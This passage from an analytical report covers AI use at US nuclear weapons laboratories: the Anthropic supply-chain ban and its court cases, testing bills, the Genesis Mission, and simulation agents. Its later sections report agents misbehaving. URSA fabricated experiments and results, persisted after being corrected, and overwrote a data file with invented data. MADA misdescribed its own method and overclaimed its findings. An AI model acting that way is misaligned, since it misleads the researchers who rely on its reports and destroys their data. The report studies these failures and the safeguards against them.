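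Agencies reacted at different speeds. The Department of Health and Human Services cut off its staff's access the following Monday, according to NOTUS. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Department of Energy was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", but gave no date for switching Claude off. The order threatened access for nearly 10,000 people at Livermore, but it is unclear how many lost it, or for how long.

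Hegseth's ban on contractors created another problem, because some contractors that run the national laboratories also work for the military. Buntz found that federally funded laboratories were unsure whether using Claude to summarise a paper or fix code might endanger their government work. Compliance teams were freezing new uses of Claude, separating accounts by contract and testing other companies' models.

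### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had issued its designation under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the president's order, the ban on contractors and one of the designations. She found that the government could have just stopped using Claude, and that its broader measures "appear designed to punish Anthropic" for criticising it in public. The law behind that designation deals with covert sabotage rather than positions a supplier takes openly in negotiations, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *Federal Court Enjoins Trump Administration’s Anthropic Ban for Government Contractors*. Taft adds that officials produced nearly all the supporting documents within two days.

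Lin's ruling bound the Department of Energy, among other agencies, according to Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation*. But the *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) let agencies take any lawful step they could have taken before the president's order. The department could still stop using Claude for its own reasons, so the ruling did not guarantee that Livermore could keep it. The government gave notice of an appeal on 2 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026).

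On 27 August Lin permanently struck down the same designation and the ban on contractors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The report's summary of the ruling does not mention the president's order, so that order's current status is less clear.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the second designation. On 25 September it ruled two to one that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep enforcing its March order to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days, a deadline that passed in early September. The weapons laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, so this order does not itself remove Claude from them.

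The ruling may still affect the laboratories' other suppliers. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the majority had given the defence secretary "(and others)" almost unchecked power over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that companies can no longer be sure which conduct counts as a supply-chain risk. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would grant it. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the government, which is a fairly small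 number to base a prediction on.

### A tool that can vanish

One lesson people draw from these events is that a laboratory should not depend on a single supplier. The president's order reached Claude's users without warning, and it was one of several interruptions that year in which the users had done nothing wrong. On 12 June the Department of Commerce told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its new models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer and restored them only after the department lifted the restriction on 30 June. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that parts of the National Security Agency also lost Mythos 5 that month because of the supply-chain dispute.

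However, a chatbot is much easier to replace than a supercomputer. Health department staff were told to move to other approved AI tools, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. How hard it is to switch depends on what people use the model for. Someone who asks Claude to summarise papers can switch in an afternoon, but a team that has spent months checking how Claude runs its simulation tools would have to repeat the checks, because a different model makes different mistakes. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress ask how difficult and costly it is for agencies to switch.

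Hegseth saw a different danger in dependence, accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon's remedy is to require every AI supplier to accept "any lawful use". Such a clause would stop a company from restricting a tool on principle, but it would not have helped Livermore, where the threat came from the government.

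Using several suppliers protects against both dangers. By May 2026 the Pentagon had approved AI products from eight companies for its classified systems. But *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that each new partner or cloud connection gives attackers another way in, so a laboratory that adds suppliers for resilience has more systems to defend. The paper recommends strict checks on who can join shared data systems and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

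A sealed copy like the one at Los Alamos protects a laboratory if its supplier closes the account or goes out of business, but it would not have helped under the president's order, which covered all use of Anthropic's technology wherever it ran. A laboratory preparing for that kind of ban needs a second company's model that it has already approved and tested on its own work.

### A model that nobody checks

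The other lesson is that the public can go on using a model after the government stops buying it. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store the day after the president's order. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May. In June it released Fable 5 to the public, a far newer model than those NNSA had tested when it drew up its warning signs. A more capable model may work out things that its predecessors could not, and only people who know the secrets can check for this.

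The president's order made no exception for safety testing. Even if officials decided that testing did not count as "use", the partnership was voluntary, and both sides now had reasons to leave it. Anthropic was suing the government and might hesitate to give it special access, and officials might be wary of working with a company that the president had called "out-of-control".

The government may also still be keeping track of Claude's capabilities. It can test a model without buying it, and Anthropic can run the classifier without NNSA's help. The company said it had released Mythos 5 in June "in collaboration with" the government. An executive order of 2 June also called for a voluntary system in which government and industry would evaluate frontier models together. This does not confirm that NNSA still tests Claude for nuclear secrets, but it shows that the February order did not end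 all cooperation. The main reason for a remedy is that the testing could easily stop. The most direct remedy is a law that requires testing whether or not the government is a customer.

### Two bills to make testing a duty

The table compares two such laws proposed in Congress, the Senate bill *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) and the House bill known as the ATOMIC Act, described in *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

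| | Senate bill (S. 2938) | ATOMIC Act (H.R. 9965) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 29 September 2025 | 27 July 2026 |
| Sponsors | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Celeste Maloy (Republican), Sara Jacobs (Democrat) |
| Who tests | Department of Energy | NNSA and the national laboratories |
| Risks | Loss of control, use by adversaries, threats to infrastructure, civil liberties and jobs | Nuclear risks |
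| Developers covered | Those whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Those that invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years |
| What they must provide | On request, code, training data and model weights | Secure access and technical information |
| First report to Congress | Within 360 days | Within one year |
| Duration | Seven years | Seven years |

The ATOMIC Act is closer to what NNSA did with Claude. Its definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes a model producing Restricted Data or giving technical help likely to serve the unlawful development of a nuclear weapon, according to Deseret News (2026). The definition also covers loss of control over nuclear weapons or facilities, and "scheming" by an AI system in connection with them. The laboratories would test models for these risks and recommend safeguards.

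Deseret News adds that heavy use of computing power, above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations per second, could also bring a developer under the ATOMIC Act. This should probably be 10²⁶ operations in total, the figure in the Senate bill. El Capitan could perform that many in about 21 months at its measured 64-bit speed, but it would take 55 million such machines to perform them in one second.

The Senate bill is stricter. A developer that refused to take part could not release its model and would be fined at least $1 million for each day it was in violation. But the bill requires developers only to take part and hand over what the department asks for, so a developer whose model did badly in the tests could still release it. The minimum fine is also small for the largest companies. At its May rate, Anthropic was earning about $129 million a day.

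Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told Deseret News that the ATOMIC Act is about research and that Congress can discuss "guardrails" later. He also argued that testing the largest developers would in effect cover smaller ones, because many smaller companies train their models on answers from larger companies' models. He gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. This argument is only partly convincing, because a model trained on Claude's answers might pick up some of Claude's knowledge but would not come with the classifier, a separate program that Anthropic runs.

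Either bill would have made testing less dependent on good relations between Anthropic and the government. But the Senate bill in particular would also give the government more power over companies with which it may be in dispute. A developer in a contract dispute might have to hand its weights to a department that is also a customer. Those weights would need strong protection, because CSIS considers unreleased models a valuable target for foreign spies. The ATOMIC Act's sponsors promise to protect trade secrets.

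Neither bill has become law. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no later action. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

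## The Genesis Mission: joining the laboratories' computers and data

While Congress considered making AI testing compulsory, the Department of Energy was building a system to give hundreds of research teams access to AI models and the department's data and supercomputers. President Trump ordered this on 24 November 2025 in Executive Order 14363, which launched the Genesis Mission. Livermore's ignition forecast, Oak Ridge's sensor recordings and the chatbot at Los Alamos began as separate projects on separate machines, and Genesis is meant to connect such work. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, leads the mission and calls his vision an "Internet of Science", as Zhang (2026) reported in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

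### What the order requires

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an order published in the Federal Register, requires the energy secretary to set up an "American Science and Security Platform". The platform should combine supercomputers, secure cloud computing, AI agents, simulation and design tools, scientific datasets and equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing. It should also offer foundation models for different sciences. These models are large neural networks that learn from broad collections of data and that users then adapt to particular tasks.

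The order sets its deadlines in days, which work out to the dates below.

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific and technical challenges |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify the computers, storage and networks available |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add data from other agencies, universities and companies |
| 22 July 2026 | Review robotic laboratories and factories that AI could direct |
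| 21 August 2026 | Seek to show the platform working on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 | Send the president the first yearly report |

Some of the data will be synthetic, meaning the department's own computers generated them. A user at another laboratory may not know which simulation code produced the data, or which of the code's errors a model trained on the data may have inherited. The order calls for provenance tracking, a record of where data came from, which would help users find out.

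The platform must meet federal rules on classified information, cybersecurity and supplier security. For outside partners, the secretary must write standard contracts, settle who owns inventions (including those from experiments that AI directs) and apply "uniform and stringent" rules on access to data, models and computers. Users need vetting to "the highest standards", which the order leaves the department to define.

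The yearly report must cover the platform's capabilities, users, research results and partnerships. The order does not require the department to count security breaches, accidents or wrong results, or to publish the report or send it to Congress. Progress towards the department's goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science within a decade, or about 7 per cent growth a year, will also be hard to judge. The report must include publications, but AI can help people write more papers without helping them discover more.

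### From a question to an experiment

A Department of Energy presentation for research applicants describes two main parts of the platform. The American Science Cloud will catalogue and move data, host models and start calculations on the laboratories' supercomputers. The Transformational AI Models Consortium, a group of laboratory teams, will write reusable software for preparing data, evaluating models and coordinating agents. Both were among the four initiatives in the first round of awards, worth $320 million, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025).

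Suppose a chemist wants to recover samarium, a rare-earth metal, from old magnets. After signing in, the chemist searches the catalogue for measurements of how samarium compounds dissolve and adapts a model to them. The model scores 10,000 combinations of acidity and temperature. An agent sends the best 200 to a supercomputer for detailed simulation, and a robotic laboratory tests the best 20 of those. The results go back into the data, the model adjusts, and the cycle repeats.

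Pacific Northwest National Laboratory already runs the experimental part of such a cycle. According to the Department of Energy, its AI agents plan and improve ways of separating metals and have recovered samarium from magnets and high-purity magnesium from wastewater. The department says the agents can cut the search for a good method from months or years to days.

The cycle suits this problem because the last step exposes mistakes made in the earlier ones. If the simulation is wrong, little samarium comes out and the chemist knows within days. A team designing a warhead could use the same data catalogue, models and agents, but it could not run the decisive experiment.

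### A recorded demonstration

The department showed the platform to the public at a summit in Washington on 22 July 2026. After several delays and false starts, the audience watched a pre-recorded video, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). The video showed a "Model Access Gateway", where a user picks an AI model and receives a key without waiting for a purchase. Users can also access laboratory datasets and simulation agents, and connect their own tools. Brian Spears, who led Livermore's ignition forecast and is now the mission's technical director, told the audience that the platform was "here today". Johney Green, the director of Savannah River National Laboratory, spoke more cautiously of using it "as it emerges".

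The main technical achievement demonstrated was single sign-on, which lets people from any partner institution use the whole platform with one account. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge told FedScoop that this had been both an administrative and a technical problem. That is plausible, since each laboratory has its own contractor and rules. But a video cannot show how long users wait for a supercomputer or how often an agent fails.

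By November the Department of Energy reported that researchers were using the platform. It now includes a version of URSA, a set of Los Alamos agents that plan research, write and run code and summarise papers. Other parts have not yet been added, such as the models and data from Sandia's MALA software, which the department says "will be included". MALA predicts how electrons are arranged in a material, which the simpler machine-learned potentials leave out. It has handled more than 100,000 atoms, and for 2,000 atoms it ran over 5,000 times faster than the standard quantum calculation.

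MALA won an award in 2023, two years before Genesis began, so its speed is not a result of the mission. Genesis could still contribute if its platform makes MALA easy enough to use that people outside Sandia adopt it. The number of users would be a simple first measure, but the department's descriptions of URSA and MALA do not include it.

### Twenty-six challenges

In February 2026 the department published the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, a list of 26 problems for the platform. Eighteen are mainly civilian:

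- **Energy and infrastructure:** nuclear power, fusion, the electricity grid, underground energy sources, water supply, data centres, buildings and the clean-up of nuclear waste.
- **Industry:** manufacturing, biotechnology, critical minerals and microelectronics.
- **Basic science and its tools:** quantum algorithms, quantum devices, robotic laboratories, new materials, particle accelerators and the laws of physics.

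A few have numerical targets, such as using AI to at least halve the time it takes to deploy a nuclear reactor and to make decisions about the grid 20 to 100 times faster.

The other eight challenges belong to NNSA, and the table covers all of them. Scientific American counts seven nuclear-security challenges, leaving out the one on materials for weapons.

| Challenge | What AI would do | Promised safeguards |
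|---|---|---|
| Weapons materials | Screen materials in simulations, direct robotic laboratories and assemble the documents for approval | Scientists review the best options |
| Nuclear emergencies | Combine radiation readings, simulations and intelligence reports to advise response teams | Red teaming, human approval |
| Historical records | Turn old test reports, photographs and drawings into data for simulations | Access controls, quality checks |
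| Experiments | Schedule experiments, steer them as they run and compare the measurements with simulations | Approval steps, audit logs |
| Design and production | Connect weapon designers and factories through a shared digital twin | Validated models, human involvement |
| Proliferation | Search satellite images, sensor readings and other data for signs of illicit nuclear work | Continuous testing, red teaming |
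| Safety and production planning | Read safety requirements, draft hazard analyses and write work plans | Tests of AI output, audit logs |
| Nuclear forensics | Analyse nuclear material or debris to work out where it came from | Calibration, expert oversight |

A badly scheduled experiment wastes time at a busy facility, but a wrong answer in nuclear forensics could put the blame for an attack on the wrong country. The department wants faster forensics partly so that the United States can threaten swift retaliation.

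The records challenge covers eight decades of notes, prints and photographs, many of them undigitised. Los Alamos's Terrier can already search more than two million documents. The new software would also read numbers from scanned pages, reconstruct three-dimensional shapes from drawings, build meshes for simulation codes and link each design to its test results. This could save valuable records from decay and give developers more data for checking their codes.

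It could also introduce errors into the only measurements of complete nuclear explosions. Suppose that the software reads 99.9 per cent of digits correctly, and an old table contains 500 three-digit measurements. The chance that it copies the whole table without a mistake is

$$0.999^{1500} \approx 0.22$$

A physicist who then finds a mismatch between a code and the table might adjust a correct code to fit a misread digit. Reading each page with two different programs would reveal many such errors, but not a smudged 3 that both misread as an 8. People would have to check the most important numbers against the original page.

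### Safety paperwork at hazardous sites

The Department of Energy titles its safety challenge "Streamlining Production, Removing Red Tape, and Ensuring Safety in the Nuclear Enterprise". A hazardous nuclear facility operates under a "safety basis", a set of documents that identifies possible accidents and the controls that prevent them. Language models and agents would read these requirements, automate safety analyses and keep work plans up to date. The department expects this to cut planning and documentation time by more than half. It argues that slow, fragmented rules can reduce safety, and that an AI system that logs every search and decision would make compliance easier to check.

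Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group based near Livermore, argues that if the AI missed an outdated record or a badly summarised requirement, workers could be left without the right protective equipment. The group also warns that faster planning could lead a facility to run more experiments than its maintenance, staffing and waste handling can support.

An audit log only partly addresses this concern. It shows which documents the AI used, but a reviewer also has to notice hazards that are missing from them, such as a ventilation fan that broke yesterday. People who walk through the building and write the plan themselves may notice the broken fan, but they have less reason to look if they only approve a finished draft. The department could measure this danger before relying on the system by planting known hazards in practice cases and comparing how many of them experts find with and without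 an AI draft.

In July the Department of Energy replaced the list with *Genesis Mission*, a list of 33 challenges that more than 15 agencies helped to write. The historical records and safety paperwork no longer have their own challenges. A broader challenge on experiments, design and production would use historical information about the stockpile, while "keeping weapon professionals responsible for high-consequence technical judgment". The new list also includes work with the Pentagon on using AI to design nuclear and conventional weapon components, which aims to shorten development from years to months.

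### Money and partners

The executive order provides no money. Most of the funding comes from the department's regular budget, including money for work that its Office of Science already supported, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP. A 2025 budget law added $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for NNSA.

In March 2026 the department offered $293 million for research projects and received more than 5,000 submissions. In July it chose 278 teams from 342 institutions and allocated $250 million, FedScoop reported. The largest award was $60 million over three years for nuclear energy. Most of the others were small first-phase projects, for which the department had offered $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months.

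Twelve larger projects received a total of $159 million in October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The project leaders include MIT, Harvard, Fermilab and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which will build a digital twin of its experimental fusion device. The two rounds total $409 million, $116 million more than the March offer. Either the department found more money or the totals include payments from different years.

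First-phase teams have to measure whether AI improves their research enough to justify more investment. That is a better requirement than anything in the announcements about chatbots at the weapons laboratories. However, the teams have only six to nine months, and they have a strong incentive to find an advantage because those that report success can compete for $6 million to $15 million. The results would be more convincing if independent reviewers repeated some of the comparisons.

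Department of Energy and NNSA laboratories lead 87 of the July projects, according to Skinner (2026). Livermore leads ten first-phase projects and takes part in 19 others, according to Tri-Valley CAREs. Los Alamos and Sandia together lead 13, Horwath (2026) reports in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*. The three weapons laboratories therefore lead at least 23 of the 278 projects, or about 8 per cent.

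This figure is a poor guide to their share of Genesis as a whole. The March competition left out all eight NNSA challenges, which the Department of Energy said NNSA would address "through a separate mechanism", so the civilian awards are much easier to follow than the money for weapons work. The figure of more than $5 billion in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) covers commitments across the federal government, not just the department's awards.

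Companies supply models, chips and computing time. The first 24 organisations to sign agreements included Anthropic, Oracle and NVIDIA, according to ExecutiveGov. Anthropic's multi-year partnership was to cover energy, biology and research productivity, but soon afterwards, in February 2026, the president issued an order against its products. The department is also building supercomputers with companies. One of these, Oak Ridge's Lux, a partnership with AMD, came online in less than a year.

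The Department of Energy values its partners' contribution of AI tools and computing at $2.5 billion in its *FACT SHEET* (2026), updated for the mission's first anniversary. In July it had announced commitments of just over $800 million. The value of such contributions depends on how the department and its partners price them. A company may count spare computing time at the price it charges customers, although providing it costs much less. Free access can also tie researchers to one company's model after the offer ends.

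Gil wants more permanent support for the mission, and says Congress needs to spend more on research and pass a bipartisan law to establish it, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). He has also rejected reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis, Zhang reported. Both sides could be partly right, since the department may be continuing some projects, such as fusion research, under the Genesis name without cutting their funding while dropping others to make room for AI. A list of what each office stopped funding would help settle the dispute.

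### Weapons work and open science

Scientific American argues that most public descriptions of Genesis emphasise science, although many of the challenges serve the nuclear weapons programme. Livermore, Los Alamos and the department's headquarters did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. The criticism is fair about emphasis, but the department has not hidden the weapons work. It published the eight challenges under plain titles, and its July list openly includes the design of nuclear weapon components.

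Tri-Valley CAREs infers that most of Livermore's AI work relates to weapons, because weapons activities make up about 89 per cent of the laboratory's requested budget for fiscal 2027. The budget share does not show this for the Genesis awards, which came from a civilian competition. One of Livermore's projects, for example, uses an unclassified computer to design proteins that capture rare-earth metals. But the group is right that civilian projects can strengthen the staff and equipment that weapons work also uses, especially at the National Ignition Facility.

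The group also asks for details of each project's funding, location, partners, demand for energy and water, and links to weapons programmes. The department could publish most of this information for unclassified projects without revealing secrets. For classified projects, it could still publish total spending and any effects on nearby communities.

### Dangerous results and trusted answers

Bahrad Sokhansanj, a former Livermore researcher now at the Institute for Law & AI, worries about discoveries that could help an attacker. He told Scientific American that faster biological research might produce a guide to making a biological weapon, and that hackers might steal it. He suggests spending some of the mission's resources on cybersecurity and countermeasures. His institute sees the executive order as a chance to modernise oversight of such research.

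The department has taken some steps in this direction. Its March competition included a topic on cybersecurity for AI-driven research, and the July list has a challenge on detecting biological threats and tracing their source. The order also requires partners to follow the rules on classified information and exports. These measures mostly address theft and untrustworthy users, and do less about a vetted researcher whose agent finds something dangerous while looking for something useful. To address that risk, someone has to decide in advance which results an agent should hold back for review, much as classification officers do for weapons information.

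Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, worries that people will believe AI's answers too readily. He told Scientific American that many people think of AI as "an oracle that can tell you truth", which he considers especially dangerous when they are assessing a possible attack. Lin does not oppose all use of AI in nuclear work, and he stresses that nobody is proposing to let it launch weapons.

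The department's plans for emergencies include human approval and estimates of uncertainty, which address Lin's concern in principle. But the department also aims to cut the time between detection and response from days to hours, and to embed AI in "critical decision loops". Officials are less able to question an answer when they have less time. An estimate of uncertainty also helps only if it is calibrated, and there is no record of real nuclear attacks by terrorists to check it against. Developers can use exercises instead, but these test only the kinds of attack that their designers thought of.

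### One account, many laboratories

A shared platform also concentrates risk. If each of the 342 institutions in the July awards had a 1 per cent chance per year of losing a usable account to an attacker, and these chances were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be

$$1 - 0.99^{342} \approx 97\%$$

Single sign-on may let someone who steals one account enter several laboratories' systems, rather than having to break into each one separately. An AI agent using the stolen account could also search the laboratories' data much faster than a person could. Tri-Valley CAREs warns that platforms spanning several sites may also leave more of the reasoning behind decisions in classified data, company software and model outputs that the public cannot examine.

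The Department of Energy addresses the security concern mostly through the platform's design. According to the department, the platform connects computing centres and data stores at many laboratories. It also has access controls and "secure enclaves", closed areas for sensitive data. NNSA's classified cloud, which will host the agency's first Genesis work, is separate from the networks that universities use, so a stolen university account should not give anyone access to weapons data.

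Even with an air gap between them, the two networks would share any flaw in agent software that both run. One infrastructure team works across the Department of Energy's science and energy offices and NNSA's facilities, according to the department's *Infrastructure Team Fact Sheet*. In its *Challenges Team Fact Sheet* (2026), the department promises common standards for its offices and NNSA, and common software would save both a great deal of work. On the open network, the damage from a stolen account depends on how narrowly the department limits each user's access. When the department invited research proposals in spring 2026, a group of experts was still working out the plan for cybersecurity and user vetting.

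## Aires Tide and the agents that run simulations

Aires Tide is a flight test vehicle, an 11-foot (3.4-metre) metal cone with sensors to measure the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon would be exposed to on the way to its target. NNSA displayed it on the National Mall in Washington in June 2026 and presented it as the first tangible result of the Genesis Mission. According to NNSA (2026), the laboratories used AI to develop it "15 times cheaper and seven times faster" than traditional manufacturing would allow. The AI was an agent, a language model connected to simulation programs. Livermore and Los Alamos have published far more about how such agents work and fail than about the vehicle.

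### From a sketch to thousands of simulations

A physics code needs an input file, or "deck", that sets out the shapes, materials and starting conditions. Designers spend much of their time writing decks, submitting jobs and collecting results, and a simulation agent can do this work for them. The user asks in plain words for, say, a fusion capsule that ignites and has a fuel layer within certain limits. The language model writes the decks, sends them to the supercomputer, reads the results and chooses the next designs to try. It repeats this until the results stop improving or the user stops it. Because the physics code still does the calculations, a bad design from the language model should only waste computing time, as long as the agent actually runs the code and reports the results accurately.

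Livermore's Multi-Agent Design Assistant (MADA) divides the work among several agents. One plans, one proposes designs, one builds the geometry and mesh, and one submits and monitors the jobs. Each can use only a short list of functions, such as submitting a batch of runs or measuring one quantity in the results. Menon, Jekel and colleagues found in *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing* (2026) that agents worked reliably with such narrow functions. The software behind a function can reject an incorrect value and return an error message explaining what was wrong.

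In one demonstration, a designer gave MADA a hand-drawn diagram of a fusion capsule and a written request. An open-source language model, which the team had trained further on internal documents about Livermore's MARBL code, wrote a complete deck. It then ran thousands of simulations of different capsule shapes and produced a new design, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design*. Buntz (2025), in *LLNL touts AI agent to help with fusion target design*, reported that the system ran on El Capitan and a smaller related machine, Tuolumne. Menon and colleagues later used OpenAI's models without extra training and put the necessary expert knowledge into the instructions instead. MADA's code is now on GitHub, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *MADA Setup Reference Card* (2026).

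### Twenty capsules out of twenty

*Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues, 2025) describes one capsule search in detail. The assistant, MADA, varied the thickness of five layers. To save time, it used a surrogate model trained on about 3,000 MARBL simulations. For each capsule, the surrogate produced a graph of the fuel's temperature against its areal density (density multiplied by radius), with a curve marking the threshold for ignition. The language model determined from the graph whether the capsule had crossed the curve.

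Only one of the first 20 capsules crossed it, and eight returned no values. The agent then concentrated on designs similar to the successful one, and 15 of the next 20 crossed. In the final round all 20 did, but they were nearly identical, with gas regions between 550 and 575 micrometres in radius, which makes the result less impressive. Shachar and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional optimisation program would also have succeeded. They prefer the agent because it explains its choices and a user can redirect it in conversation.

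The published tables show that the agent's explanations are not always right. The agent reported that it had picked the first 20 capsules by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each variable's range into 20 equal intervals and takes one value from each. But two of its gas radii, 210 and 216 micrometres, fall in the same interval, and other intervals are empty. In the first ten capsules, all five layers get thicker together, so those trials could not show which layer mattered. The agent's summary gives the best design an areal density of 0.21 grams per square centimetre, but the same five thicknesses produced 0.18 in the final round. Values in that round ranged only from 0.17 to 0.20, so the designs it was ranking differed by no more than this discrepancy.

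None of this harmed the search much, but the agent's description of its method would have misled a designer who relied on it. The search also took place entirely in simulation. The surrogate's pictures show only how conditions vary with radius and time, so they leave out the lopsided flaws that weakened many real shots at the National Ignition Facility. Shachar and colleagues say that the method would need calibration against experiments, estimates of uncertainty and validation before anyone used it to design a real shot.

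### Ripples, jets and a useful swap

Menon and colleagues tested MADA on ripples at the boundary between two materials. A shock wave can make such ripples grow into jets, which can ruin a fusion capsule. In the first test, the agents tried 40 starting conditions on Tuolumne and improved the score by 10 per cent in about 40 minutes. Menon and colleagues say that such a study typically takes a person days, but they did not time anyone doing the same task.

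The second test compared MADA with a conventional optimiser, using a surrogate that predicts the jet when one copper plate hits another. In all five attempts, MADA found the surface with the smallest jet in fewer than 40 trials, while many of the optimiser's 100 runs got stuck on worse answers. The best surface was flat, which an expert could have guessed, because a flat surface has no ripples for the shock to amplify. When the goal was the largest jet, MADA settled on a good answer but missed the best one, which some of the optimiser's runs found. It nevertheless called its answer the "global champion". Menon and colleagues report that the agents' explanations made experts more confident, but this one could have persuaded an expert to stop looking too soon.

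The third and largest test used 1,800 MARBL simulations of a heavy fluid pushing into a lighter one to find the conditions that produced the least mixing. After 200 runs the agents had two promising designs, which started from different ripple patterns. They proposed refining each design and also trying each one with the other's pattern. Refinement took 1,420 runs and reduced mixing by about 17 per cent compared with the best of the first 200. One of the swaps took only 60 runs and reduced it by 27 per cent. This is good evidence that an agent can propose a worthwhile experiment, but not that it is better than a person. A statistician might well have suggested the same swap, and nobody else worked on the problem for comparison.

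People approved each follow-up study before it began. Menon and colleagues had first let the agents work alone, and the agents wasted computing time on badly conceived runs.

### Invented experiments

Los Alamos's URSA (Universal Research and Scientific Agent) has more freedom than MADA because it can search the web and write its own programs.

In *URSA*, Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues (2025) asked the agent of that name to design a five-layer fusion target with Helios, a one-dimensional simulation code. Its first design produced no fusion, but it found a nearly optimal one in fewer than ten simulations. The researchers compared this with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. Starting from ten designs spread across the range, the best Bayesian run needed 47 simulations to do as well. Starting from 50, it needed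 18 more.

URSA had an advantage in the comparison because its instructions included a published paper on similar targets and the yield to aim for, while the optimiser had neither. The result therefore mainly shows the value of background knowledge, which a language model can use and a standard optimiser cannot. That advantage would probably shrink for a design unlike anything in the literature.

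Grosskopf and colleagues also describe several failures. They asked URSA to find alloys that perform well at very low temperatures. It planned to forge and weld samples, then reported that the samples had passed their tests, although it had no means of making or testing anything. It kept doing this after the researchers repeatedly told it that it could not perform experiments. In another case, a faulty connection prevented URSA from using Helios. It noted the problem, then wrote up a successful optimisation anyway, inventing both the graph and the best design. In a third case, it hit an error with a data file and overwrote the file with made-up data in the correct format. The researchers recovered the original only because they had a backup.

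Failures like these remove the protection that a physics code normally provides, because the code never runs. They are also easy to miss in a large study. Suppose that an agent invents ten of 1,800 results and a reviewer checks a random 5 per cent of them. The chance of finding at least one invented result is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

A program could catch all ten by comparing each result with the supercomputer's own record of completed jobs. Grosskopf and colleagues recommend logs that do not depend on the language model. They also advise users to isolate agents from important data and give them only the access they need.

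URSA uses a language model to check whether each command is safe to run, but the model's instructions are to assume that Python programs are safe because they come from "a trusted source". URSA writes many of those programs itself, so the check would probably approve one that destroyed a data file.

### What the AI designed

Sandia's engineers used a similar loop for Aires Tide. Daniel Turner, who led the laboratory's work on the vehicle, described it in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. An engineer might want a structure that holds the payload in a certain place and keeps it from overheating in flight, and the AI would run simulations, compare the results and offer several options. El Capitan calculated heat flow and vibration. SIGNAL Media calls the language model "OpenAI Version 3", which is presumably o3, the model on Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer.

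The AI designed the vehicle's internal shape and structure, including the positions of sensors and power connections, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*. It also helped engineers make the vehicle more resistant to heat and stress. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used AI to optimise the payload and contributed modelling and simulation. Engineers set the goals, connected the AI to their tools, and printed, assembled and flew the vehicles. "AI-assisted" would describe this division of labour better than Sandia's term, "AI-designed". The laboratories have not said how many of the AI's options the engineers rejected or changed, which would be a more useful measure of its contribution.

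Ordinary commercial models are meant to refuse many requests about nuclear weapons. In *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026), NNSA administrator Brandon Williams explains that the laboratories licensed a commercial frontier model with guardrails "specially configured for national security use cases". They ran it on air-gapped classified computers.

Williams does not say which guardrails changed or how. The supplier might have adjusted a separate filter, which it could easily restore, or retrained the model. Retraining can also affect how a model answers other questions, so the laboratories would need to repeat their accuracy tests. In either case, preventing misuse depends more on guards, clearances and the air gap than it does with the public version. A stolen copy of a model retrained to refuse less would also be more useful to a bomb-maker than a stolen copy of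 the public one.

### Seven times faster than what?

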